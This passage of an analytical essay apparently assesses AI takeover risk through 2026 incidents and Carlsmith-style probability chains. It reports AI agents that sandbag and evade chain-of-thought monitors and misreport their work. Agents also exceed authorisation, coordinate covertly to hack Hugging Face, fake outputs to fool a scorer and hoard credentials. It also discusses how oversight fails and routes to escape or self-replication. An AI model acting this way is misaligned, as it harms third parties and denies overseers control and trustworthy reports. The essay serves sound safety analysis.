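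Anthropic at first accepted this explanation, but later reran the model from various points in the record with stronger evidence that the setting was real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do real harm, but continued until the evidence was unambiguous. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the record, the model's reasoning also misled one of them into accepting that no real harm was occurring.

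Anthropic then built a replica of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before every such action, the newer models said the setting was a simulation, and this time they were right. Nobody can tell from a replica whether they would stop if they were attacking a real company or whether they habitually call everything a simulation.

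These incidents show that tests can miss serious faults, though for a different reason than Cotra gives. The models pursued only their assigned task, worked alone, and did not try to hide what they did. Anthropic's tests missed the problem because nobody had thought of an exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. A company can add that test once it knows about the gap, but in the scenario the first such failure could be irreversible.

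Even careful tests of the same model can give opposite results. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, describes Astra as better at staying within its authorised limits than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

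The UK AI Security Institute also tested Astra in simulated hacking exercises before its release. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol. In such an attack, the attacker plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. Astra sometimes noted that an action was out of bounds but went ahead because it considered the action harmless.

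The institute ran these tests without OpenAI's usual safeguards, and Astra may have recognised that it was in a simulation. Some of the increase may also reflect greater skill, since a weaker model could attempt the same attack and fail. But OpenAI's favourable result on ordinary coding tasks was a poor guide to how Astra would behave in a hacking exercise.

OpenAI also reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. Developers check models partly by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes down as it works. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on tests, it did so without the company's monitors noticing. It also sometimes evaded them when told to carry out certain acts of sabotage.

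OpenAI points out that this evidence comes largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring, and that Astra breaks safety rules less often than Sol overall. That is a reasonable defence of the release, but it is less reassuring about testing in general. Developers rely on tests to learn about a model's motives, yet if the model can secretly underperform, they have to trust its motives before they can trust the results.

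The reasoning of future systems may be even harder to read. According to Fortune (2026), Astra uses a looped transformer, a design that runs information through the same layers several times, so that a model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Kokotajlo urged OpenAI to lead an industry standard, which would be meant to prevent unreadable reasoning like Agent-3's in *AI 2027*.

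The best recent evidence against Cotra's argument is a study Anthropic published in August 2026, which tested whether AI agents can reliably fix common alignment failures through further training. Claude worked as an automated researcher on ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It found training methods that reduced all ten without making the models less capable. The best methods also worked on tests Claude hadn't seen, in long simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, and on models more than four times as large. For deception, Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap between the original score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

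This answers the reasonable worry that each fix works only on the test it was designed for. It also suggests that if AI speeds up capabilities research, it could speed up some safety research too. But all ten failures were known problems, each with a score that improves as the problem shrinks. Cotra expects training to remove problems like these, and she is concerned about a fault that doesn't affect the score. She predicted that people on both sides would cite this sort of success for years as evidence for their own view.

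That prediction has held up well, but it exposes a weakness in her argument. If bad test results count as warnings and good ones as possible deception, no ordinary test could count against her argument, and researchers can't yet settle the question by reading a system's goals from its weights. The evidence so far that tests miss serious faults is much stronger than the evidence that any current system is hiding a long-term plan.

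### Going ahead despite a warning

A developer that does see warning signs may still go ahead if it thinks a rival's system would be worse. Suppose that a company believes its new system has a 10% chance of causing a permanent catastrophe if deployed now. Six months of further work would reduce the risk to 4%, but a less careful rival, whose system carries a 20% risk, may deploy first. If *p* is the chance of that, and whichever system comes first decides the outcome, the risk of waiting is

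(1 − *p*) × 4% + *p* × 20%

If the rival has a 30% chance of going first, waiting carries an 8.8% risk of catastrophe, which is lower than the 10% risk of deploying now. If the rival has a 50% chance, waiting carries a 12% risk, so deploying now is safer. The two options are equally risky when the rival's chance of going first is 37.5%. A company could therefore deploy a system that it thinks has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and sincerely believe that it is making the world safer.

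The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

| Assumption | Risk if the company deploys now | Risk of waiting if the rival has a 30% chance of going first | Risk of waiting if that chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rival's system carries a 20% risk | 10% | 8.8% | 12% |
| The rival's system carries only a 10% risk | 10% | 5.8% | 7% |
| An agreement halves the chance that the rival goes first | 10% | 6.4% | 8% |
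| Both systems end up in use, whichever comes first | 28% | 23.2% | 23.2% |

If the rival's system is no more dangerous than the company's own, waiting is safer, unless the rival is certain to go first, in which case waiting makes no difference. The case for hurrying therefore depends on believing that the rival is more reckless. Companies know little about each other's safety work and have strong reasons to think well of their own. Two companies may both rush because each believes the other is twice as dangerous, even though at least one of them must be wrong.

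The last row of the table covers the case where the two systems can fail independently and the company finishes its safety work even if the rival goes first. Deploying first then achieves nothing unless the company's system somehow keeps the rival's dangerous one out of use. To do that, the company would need a very large lead, and it might have to use its own possibly unsafe system against the rival.

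A company's actions can also change the chance that its rival goes first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a company that hurries may create the threat it fears. An agreement can make opponents less likely to race. In the example, cutting the chance that the rival goes first from 50% to 25% makes waiting the safer choice again.

Developers' mistakes about the safety of their own systems make early deployment more likely. Suppose five developers have equally dangerous systems and each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly judging its system safe. There is then a 67% chance that at least one makes this mistake and deploys. The first developer to deploy is likely to be the one that has underestimated the danger most.

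The calculation also leaves out what the company gains by going first. If its managers would accept two extra percentage points of risk for the profit and prestige, they would deploy whenever waiting carried a risk above 8%, which it does once the rival has more than a 25% chance of going first. If that chance were 30%, they would deploy even though waiting was safer by their own estimates. They could still blame the rival for their decision, and outsiders would find it hard to prove them wrong.

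In practice, nobody would have figures as definite as these. Cotra expects strong pressure to interpret ambiguous evidence optimistically, because a system that appears well behaved could help cure diseases and give its owner an economic or military advantage. A safety team might put the risk at 10% and the sales team at 1%, with no test to show which is right. The committee in AI 2027 faces much the same problem when it votes to keep using Agent-4.

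### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It had planned to release the model in October as part of ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that internal tests found more deceptive behaviour than in the previous model. GPT-6.1 sometimes gave an inaccurate account of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without asking them.

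The new model's greater ability to finish difficult tasks may have been part of the problem. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less likely to stop before completing a task but more willing to use outside tools when that could be unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* presents this as a trade-off between persistence and staying within authorised limits. The trade-off is plausible because a system that learns never to give up may treat a safety rule as an obstacle. It also fits Cotra's first premise, since it is much easier to reward a system for finishing a task than for showing restraint.

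Like the pauses in training, this decision is good evidence that developers sometimes hold back even when rivals are close behind. The release was only weeks away, and a more persistent agent would have been valuable. OpenAI had also slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra in August because it couldn't rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It released that model a few weeks later with stronger safeguards, including monitoring of all tool use by customers, although it knew that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor.

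But this was a fairly easy test of OpenAI's resolve. GPT-6.1's faults showed up in testing, whereas a system that played the training game well would have passed. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra to sell, and customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work. The test would be harder with a system that customers loved and only the safety team distrusted.

OpenAI plans to investigate why the model got worse while it continues to refine the underlying model, which could become the basis of later versions. The delay will have been worthwhile if OpenAI finds the cause and removes it. But if it simply penalises the bad behaviour until the tests no longer detect it, as Magma does, passing those tests will be weaker evidence that the model is safe.

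Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company sets a particularly high bar for models it releases to users. The scenario depends more on the company's bar for models that only its own staff use.

### Use inside the company

The scenario doesn't require a public release because, as Chan and colleagues note, the systems that speed up AI research are first used inside the company. A company that shelved a product because of safety concerns could still use the same system to write code, run experiments and help train its successor.

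Internal use can also be riskier than public use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often run "helpful-only" versions of their models internally, which comply with any request. Companies may also let a system read their private code, change experimental code, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the company's computers. Users, journalists and competitors may notice if a public product misbehaves, but they can't observe a system that is only used inside the company.

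A company may deploy an unaligned system without anyone ever deciding to. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can pass gradually from an experiment to something the whole company relies on, as staff give it more tools and more work. AI 2027 includes a vote on Agent-4, but a real company might instead grant a system many small permissions, each of which seems sensible at the time.

Companies can deliberately create a point at which a model's use can be stopped. For Astra and similar models, OpenAI has added an alignment evaluation that can block internal use, and it monitors the full record of the models' actions and chains of thought. These precautions are useful, but OpenAI designs the evaluation and can change it when a competitor gets close.

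The law requires little more. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026:

| Law | What it requires for internal use | What the authorities learn | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Large developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use, and review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company | Confidential summaries every three months, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | No definition of "extensively", and no independent check |
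| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same | The same summaries, incident reports within 72 hours, and a register of developers | The same gaps, and no protection for whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Probably covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use | A general description of safety procedures, and reports of serious incidents | Companies owe a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market |
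| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress | Developers would have to supply code, training data and weights on request | Whatever officials know to ask for | The ban on deploying systems that break the rules covers only those that leave the company |

Both state laws require a report within 24 hours if an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026).

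The European rules are the hardest to interpret. The AI Act exempts systems that a company builds and uses solely for scientific research, and a developer might claim that automated AI research qualifies. Kwon and Casper think it shouldn't, because its purpose is to build commercial products, but the question hasn't been tested. Some American state laws may also cover more than they seem to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that Colorado's AI Act defines deploying a system as using it, which could include use by the company that made it.

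All these rules would tend to lag behind a system that changes every day. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts daily throughout February. By March the model may be able to do much more, but if the company considers each change too small to matter, it doesn't have to tell anyone until the next quarterly summary. If AI research sped up, each summary would leave out more.

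Officials also can't ask about a system they don't know exists. They will learn from New York's register which companies to watch, but not which systems those companies are running. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where American inspectors work at the plants and see monitoring data as it comes in. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit in September could play a similar role, if the companies let them examine internal systems before staff come to depend on those systems.

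Neither state law requires a company to get a regulator's approval before using a system for its own research. A company could follow every rule, honestly report a low risk, and still be using an unaligned system, because its report would rest on the same tests that had missed the problem.

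## How oversight could be lost and whether it could be regained

A company that has deployed an unaligned system can still discover the problem by watching the system work, and can then correct it or switch it off. The scenario's fifth claim is that people will lose this ability as AI takes over research, and its sixth is that they won't regain it.

### How oversight weakens inside a company

Automated researchers could produce far more work than people can check. At the low end of the estimate by Chan and colleagues, one company's chips could do the work of 2 million researchers. If the company had 5,000 human staff who did nothing but check that work, each would have 400 AI researchers to supervise and just over a minute a day for each one.

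In practice the staff would have to read samples. If a system has tampered with ten pieces of work and the staff read a random 1% of the total, there is only about a 10% chance that they will read any of the ten. Even if they do, they may not notice anything wrong.

Events also move faster than people can follow. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That is quick for a large company, but a system that thinks 100 times as fast as a person, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*, does 50 hours of thinking in that time.

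Staff who no longer run experiments also lose the expertise to judge what they read, and new recruits may never acquire it.

The company also becomes less willing to stop. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI has automated most of a company's research if the company would lose more productivity by giving up its AI agents than by laying off half its engineers and researchers. Managers at such a company can still switch the agents off, but few would do it on a suspicion.

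The obvious remedy is to have AI check the work of AI. Three outside researchers had to do this in August 2026, when they investigated how OpenAI's agents came to break into Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how they worked through about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of tokens long. If the records averaged one million tokens, one person would need about 30 years of full-time work to read them. The researchers had six days at OpenAI, so they used about $400,000 worth of GPT-5.6 Sol, which wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis.

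The investigators were not happy with the result. Sol made errors that they took some time to catch, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading. Sol was also one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators saw no sign that it was lying to them, but they doubted they would have noticed. They think a careful person would have avoided most of Sol's mistakes but would have needed 30 years to do the same work, and nobody had that much time.

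An unaligned system could also corrupt the systems that come after it. Clymer and colleagues warn that it could plant its own goals in the data it writes for training its successor, falsify the results of safety experiments, fail to report bad behaviour when the company uses it as a monitor, or secretly use chips meant for experiments to do its own research. They recommend that developers keep a thorough understanding of how they train and test their systems, and that they don't let AI judge the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust it. This is sensible advice, but following it takes more time and money as the amount of work grows, which will be a burden for a company in a race.

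Faults can pass into later work without any sabotage. OpenAI trained the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack in May and June 2026. In one training run that contributed to the model, agents increasingly cheated by probing the computers around them, and the training rewarded some of this cheating. During the same period, agents in training began leaving each other messages without permission. When OpenAI later tested the model, its agents set up a new message board within about a day.

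### What happened at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent was supposed to work alone. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat and, in the process, found each other.

According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent. The rest ran on Sol, which was also available to customers.

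The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One gave out about a tenth of the assignments on the board while it was active. Others specialised in parts of the attack, and some deliberately ruined their own chances of completing their tasks to get information for the rest. They also got in each other's way and ignored each other's requests to stop.

The attack served no purpose, even for the agents. Within about four hours of the board's first message, they had a general method of producing correct answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool an automatic scorer. They had inferred from a published paper that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers, but OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

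They nevertheless ran their own programs on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI calculates in its technical report that they went from access to one small part of the system to administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was unauthorised or unethical. Of the 533 active on the board during the main phase, more than 90% joined in anyway. A few refused, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. One agent stopped because it had no authority to touch Hugging Face's systems, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. OpenAI had trained these agents to collaborate, but evidently not to check whether another agent had the authority to instruct them.

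Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own account, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the outside investigation, likewise reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. Agents had deliberately inserted false outputs in at least 7% of the records, but these were small, obvious tests of a trick meant for the imaginary scorer.

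This is somewhat reassuring about the agents' motives, but much less so about oversight, because people rely on those records to find out what agents have done, and a false record misleads a human reader as well as it does a scorer. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials because these might be useful to the group. Bostrom predicted that systems with many different goals would find reasons to acquire resources, and a few of these agents did so to pass a test.

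### How OpenAI found out and regained control

OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the first message board and getting onto the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using a message board, and advised that there was no need to stop the test.

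On 4 July the agents' activity crashed an internal service. The security team found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service, took it offline and rebuilt it, unintentionally erasing the message board. The leaders of the response didn't know what the board meant, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July the agents had a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

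Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that had by then gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's servers. On 20 July the staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and realised that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

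The attack had mostly ended by then, and OpenAI had not knowingly stopped it. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including those coordinating the attack, shut down at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some unrelated process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Once OpenAI understood the situation, it regained control fairly easily. It stopped the tests, removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created, and began to rebuild the affected servers. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models was shut down, and it had locked away their weights. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and models derived from it. But it found one more version of the family still in use on 29 July.

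That was a failure of oversight but not a loss of control, because the models still ran on OpenAI's computers and OpenAI could switch them off at any time. But for about eight weeks after the first sighting, the people with the authority to do that didn't know they had a reason to. The agents weren't trying to hide, and a system that was might have gone unnoticed for longer.

OpenAI has monitors that read its models' reasoning, but had not switched them on for these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also found that the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT can make the model over 100 times less likely to attack the computers around it. Both findings are encouraging, though OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. An alert would have helped only if somebody had acted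 on it, and nobody acted on one in June.

Most of what is known about the discovery and the repairs comes from OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked the outside investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, which leaves out the early warnings and the later attack on the company's own network. The investigators' agreement with OpenAI also excluded any assessment of how well its safeguards worked.

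Cotra, one of the investigators, called the incident a major warning shot in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, and added that it might be the last. That may be too pessimistic, because The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. But most of the lessons from this incident came from agents that wrote down exactly what they were doing.

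### The tests at the AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident within days. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters switched off to learn what they could do if misused. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, notes that AISI had also not explicitly told the agents what they were forbidden to do online.

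AISI ran its hacking challenges 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to Cyber Daily. An agent using Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of them, and one using Sol took a couple. According to AISI's technical report, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knows of no real harm.

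The activity began on 25 July and AISI noticed it on 28 July. It opened an investigation within an hour, ended the tests and published an account on 4 August. This was a good response by normal standards, but an organisation whose whole job is to watch for such behaviour still took three days to notice it. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the institute had not expected anything so severe.

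Only 10 of the 122 runs produced such an action, so a developer that tried the challenge just a handful of times could easily have missed the problem. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no such action about 65% of the time.

Outsiders can take much longer than the developer to learn of a failure. OpenAI's agents probed American government websites during the summer of 2026, and the public learned of it only in late September, when OpenAI disclosed it. Until a company discloses such an incident, nobody else can check whether it has ended.

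### Whether numbers would be enough

In all these cases, people remained far more powerful than the agents. The scenario's last claim depends on that changing, which many people assume could happen only if AI became vastly more intelligent than we are.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, disputed this in his 2022 essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so he estimated that a company that had just trained the first human-level system would already own enough chips to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

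Suppose, in round numbers, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so a copy needs about 3.2 × 10²¹ calculations a year. The computing power that trained the model could then run about 300 million copies for a year (10³⁰ / (3.2 × 10²¹)).

If each copy of the system is as capable as a skilled person, together they are something like a new country where everyone is of working age and nobody sleeps. They could earn money through remote work, steal more, buy chips, and pay or persuade people to do physical work. Eventually they could set up data centres that nobody else could safely attack. Karnofsky expected people to have little warning, because copies that wanted to win would behave well until they thought they could.

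The estimate by Chan and colleagues, which is based on the chips that one developer already owns, gives this argument some support. Its low end, 2 million researchers, is close to the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. But if the first such systems think very slowly, as Eth and Davidson warn, the effective number could be in the thousands, too few to threaten an army.

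The larger side in a conflict also doesn't always win. Around 1900, roughly a thousand officials of the Indian Civil Service, backed by soldiers, governed nearly 300 million people who had far less organisation and far fewer weapons. The AI copies Karnofsky describes would need to act together and gain access to physical force.

The Hugging Face incident is some evidence on the first of these. Agents with different tasks, which OpenAI had tried to keep apart, formed a working organisation in a few days, and most of those that came across the attack joined it. Copies of a single model with a single long-term goal might cooperate better still. But the July agents quarrelled, a few left, and the group collapsed once its coordinators stopped running. The group was far from an army and gained no physical force from the incident.

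### The case that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades and stayed under human control. They reject the view of AI as a rival population.

"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the development of products that use it, and both from the slow adoption of those products. Factory owners took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers. Adoption is even slower in fields where mistakes kill people. On this view, even if a laboratory makes a sudden breakthrough, society has years to find the faults before it trusts the technology with anything important.

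Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, meaning what its surroundings let it do. Even a very capable system can't move money without permission. Safety therefore doesn't depend entirely on giving a system the right goals. Companies can also restrict its permissions, monitor it, have outsiders audit it, and install automatic shutoffs. A system that badly misunderstands its instructions will probably show this in small jobs long before anyone gives it a large one.

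This is the best general argument against the scenario, and it explains much of what happened in 2026. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards would have made the attack far less likely, and AISI's agents failed to harm anyone because the people and companies they targeted had their own defences.

The argument about slow adoption has a gap, however, because the scenario requires only that one AI company adopt its own product for its own research, whether or not the rest of society adopts it. AI companies do that faster than anyone. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few per cent to over 80% in about 16 months, a faster change than factories made when they installed motors.

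Adding safeguards multiplies protection only if the safeguards fail independently and people keep them switched on. Suppose a company has four independent safeguards and each stops 90% of attempts to get past it. One attempt in 10,000 then gets past all four. If 20,000 agents each try once, about two succeed, and if the agents share a message board, those two may be enough to show all the others how. If the company switches off two safeguards for a test, one attempt in 100 gets through and about 200 agents succeed.

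Unlike a faulty machine, a capable system also searches for the gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that defenders can use AI to look for the same gaps first. OpenAI did this after July, when it had its own models search its infrastructure for weaknesses. This is a good answer only as long as defenders can trust the systems they use.

### Escape, and the need for people

An AI system needs chips, electricity, cooling and somebody to replace broken parts. If people can cut off any of these, they can stop it, however clever it is. A system that escaped from its developer would also face the difficulty of finding other hardware that could run a very large model.

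In 2025 AISI published RepliBench, a set of tests that break this kind of self-replication into parts, such as renting computers, copying a model's weights, and keeping a copy running. The best model it tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task, and on nine of the 20 in their hardest versions. It struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last. AISI later judged in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that models were improving at such tasks in simplified settings but were unlikely to replicate themselves outside controlled tests.

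That judgement concerned models that are now more than a year behind. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found working credentials and ran programs on another company's servers. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access to an OpenAI service. Agents could keep their access this way without any single program having to stay running, which makes it harder to be sure that a clean-up is complete. The failures of 2025 are no longer a good guide to what today's models would fail at, although neither incident went as far as a frontier model running on stolen chips.

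Suppose a system escaped and gained the use of a thousandth as many chips as its developer has. If the developer could run 20 million AI researchers, the escaped system could run 20,000. That is several times the research staff of a leading AI company, so it could do real harm. But people would probably win if they could trust the developer's 20 million. Clymer and colleagues worry more about a slow version, in which an escaped system improves itself unnoticed for months or years before it becomes extremely dangerous.

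In this scenario, the system usually has no reason to escape, because people give it what it needs, as they do with Agent-5 in AI 2027. Its need for human labour therefore protects people better from sudden extinction than from losing control. It could depend on workers who have little power over it, as dictators depend on farmers and electricians who can seldom vote them out.

### Whether people could go back

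People who discover they have lost oversight might switch the system off, return to an earlier version, or take back the computers it runs on. OpenAI did all three in some form in July. The company could do this because it wasn't yet relying on the model, still had systems it trusted, and employed people who understood its servers.

Going back to an earlier version works only if that version is sound, and the developer may not know when the fault began. OpenAI first saw the unauthorised messages in late May, but its investigation found messages from as early as 12 May, and it had to shut down derived models as well as the original. If an unaligned system had written the training data for three generations of successors, its developer might have to discard all three.

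The faster AI progresses, the more work a company loses by returning to a system that is even a few months old. A rival that doesn't go back will be far ahead, and hospitals, banks and armies that depend on the newer system may not be able to work with the older one. The decision may also have to be made on evidence as ambiguous as that against Agent-4 in AI 2027. Companies and governments could all become unwilling to reverse a loss of control long before doing so becomes physically impossible.

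Governments could prepare in ways that make it easier to stop. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments write emergency plans for a loss of control, consider limits on how fast capability may increase, and work out with data centre operators how to pause particular AI research jobs. A pause that covered every leading developer would also remove the fear of falling behind.

### What a fast take-off changes

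Slow adoption offers the least protection in a fast take-off. If AI goes from matching human experts to far surpassing them within a year, most of the change happens inside one or two companies before hospitals and banks have finished their first trials. People would have only months to find the faults that Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to find over years of ordinary use, and outsiders would never have seen the systems.

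Evidence about what AI can't do would also go out of date sooner. If AI progressed at ten times today's pace, a six-month-old test of self-replication would be as outdated as a five-year-old test is now. Warnings would also arrive closer together, leaving less time for repairs between them. OpenAI needed more than a month for its first repairs after July.

Technical safeguards should hold up somewhat better. Chan and colleagues expect that in digital fields such as computer security, attack and defence could both move at the speed of AI. The delay comes from the people who have to decide how to respond to an alarm. OpenAI is working towards monitors that can shut down serious cases without waiting for a person. This would remove the delay but also hand another part of oversight to software.

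A fast take-off weakens an AI's dependence on chips, power and human labour less than it weakens other checks, because a software explosion makes AI more capable without building any power stations. Even in *AI 2027*, Agent-5 and its successor need people for about two years after superintelligence arrives, though nobody uses that time to stop them.

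## How likely the whole chain is

The whole chain could be unlikely even if each of its six links is more likely than not. Its probability is the chance that the first link holds, times the chance that the second holds if the first does, times the chance that the third holds if the first two do, and so on. If each of these probabilities is 70%, the result is about 12%.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who was then working on existential risk at the foundation Open Philanthropy. The paper covers a broader danger than this scenario, but its argument overlaps with most of it.

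### Carlsmith's estimate

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain by having power over people.

His argument has six premises. Each percentage is the chance he gave that premise in April 2021, assuming the earlier ones are true:

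1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. This continues until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
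6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys most of humanity's long-term potential (95%).

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the premises gives 5.1%. He would have added a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit every premise, and in May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He asks readers to treat the numbers as very tentative. Low and high probabilities for the premises gave results from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

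The first two premises look much more likely to be true now than they did in 2021. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second was that planning and strategic awareness might not be very useful, but companies now compete to sell agents that plan. If the probabilities of both premises rise to 95% and the others stay the same, the probability of the whole chain is about 9%.

His premises match the scenario's links only loosely. The third and fourth premises cover the deployment of an unaligned system (link 4), and the fifth covers the loss of oversight and its permanence (links 5 and 6). Competition (link 1) is one source of the incentives in the second premise, and he also expects it to push careful developers to follow careless ones. The first premise requires powerful AI, regardless of whether people or AI systems did the research behind it (link 2).

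Carlsmith's argument does not require one developer's lead to grow (link 3). Its fourth and fifth premises concern total damage, so the systems causing it could belong to many developers. Carlsmith says he emphasizes rapid self-improvement and one actor dominating the world less than some writers do, though he thinks a fast take-off would make matters worse.

His figure therefore covers more than this scenario, which is only one way his premises could come true. Someone who accepts 10% and thinks half of such catastrophes would involve a single developer pulling ahead would give the scenario about 5%.

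### How multiplying can mislead

Nate Soares thinks Carlsmith's 5% estimate is much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain give each step of an argument a probability of about 50%. Multiplying these probabilities gives 12.5% for three steps and less than 2% for six, whatever the argument is about. Carlsmith's estimate falls between those results, so Soares suspects that it reflects the method more than the evidence.

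Carlsmith had tried to guard against this by restating his argument with three premises, which also gave about 5%. This is a weak check, because he deliberately made the two sets of numbers agree.

The more serious problem is that the links may be correlated. In the example of six links at 70%, suppose that if the first link holds, each of the other five has a 90% chance. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.7 × 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Each of those five links can still be 70% likely overall, as long as it is only about 23% likely when the first one fails. Someone who estimated each link separately and multiplied the results would get about 12%, less than a third of the correct figure.

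Some of the scenario's links are probably correlated. A fast take-off would make a widening gap, a rushed deployment and a late response all more likely, and incompetent governments might too. In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith accepts both as possible common causes, but he points out that the difficulty of aligning AI has little to do with how soon AI arrives or how well governments respond.

In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same six premises to a group of superforecasters. Their answers differ from Carlsmith's in the opposite direction from Soares's:

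| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such systems become possible | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
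| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |
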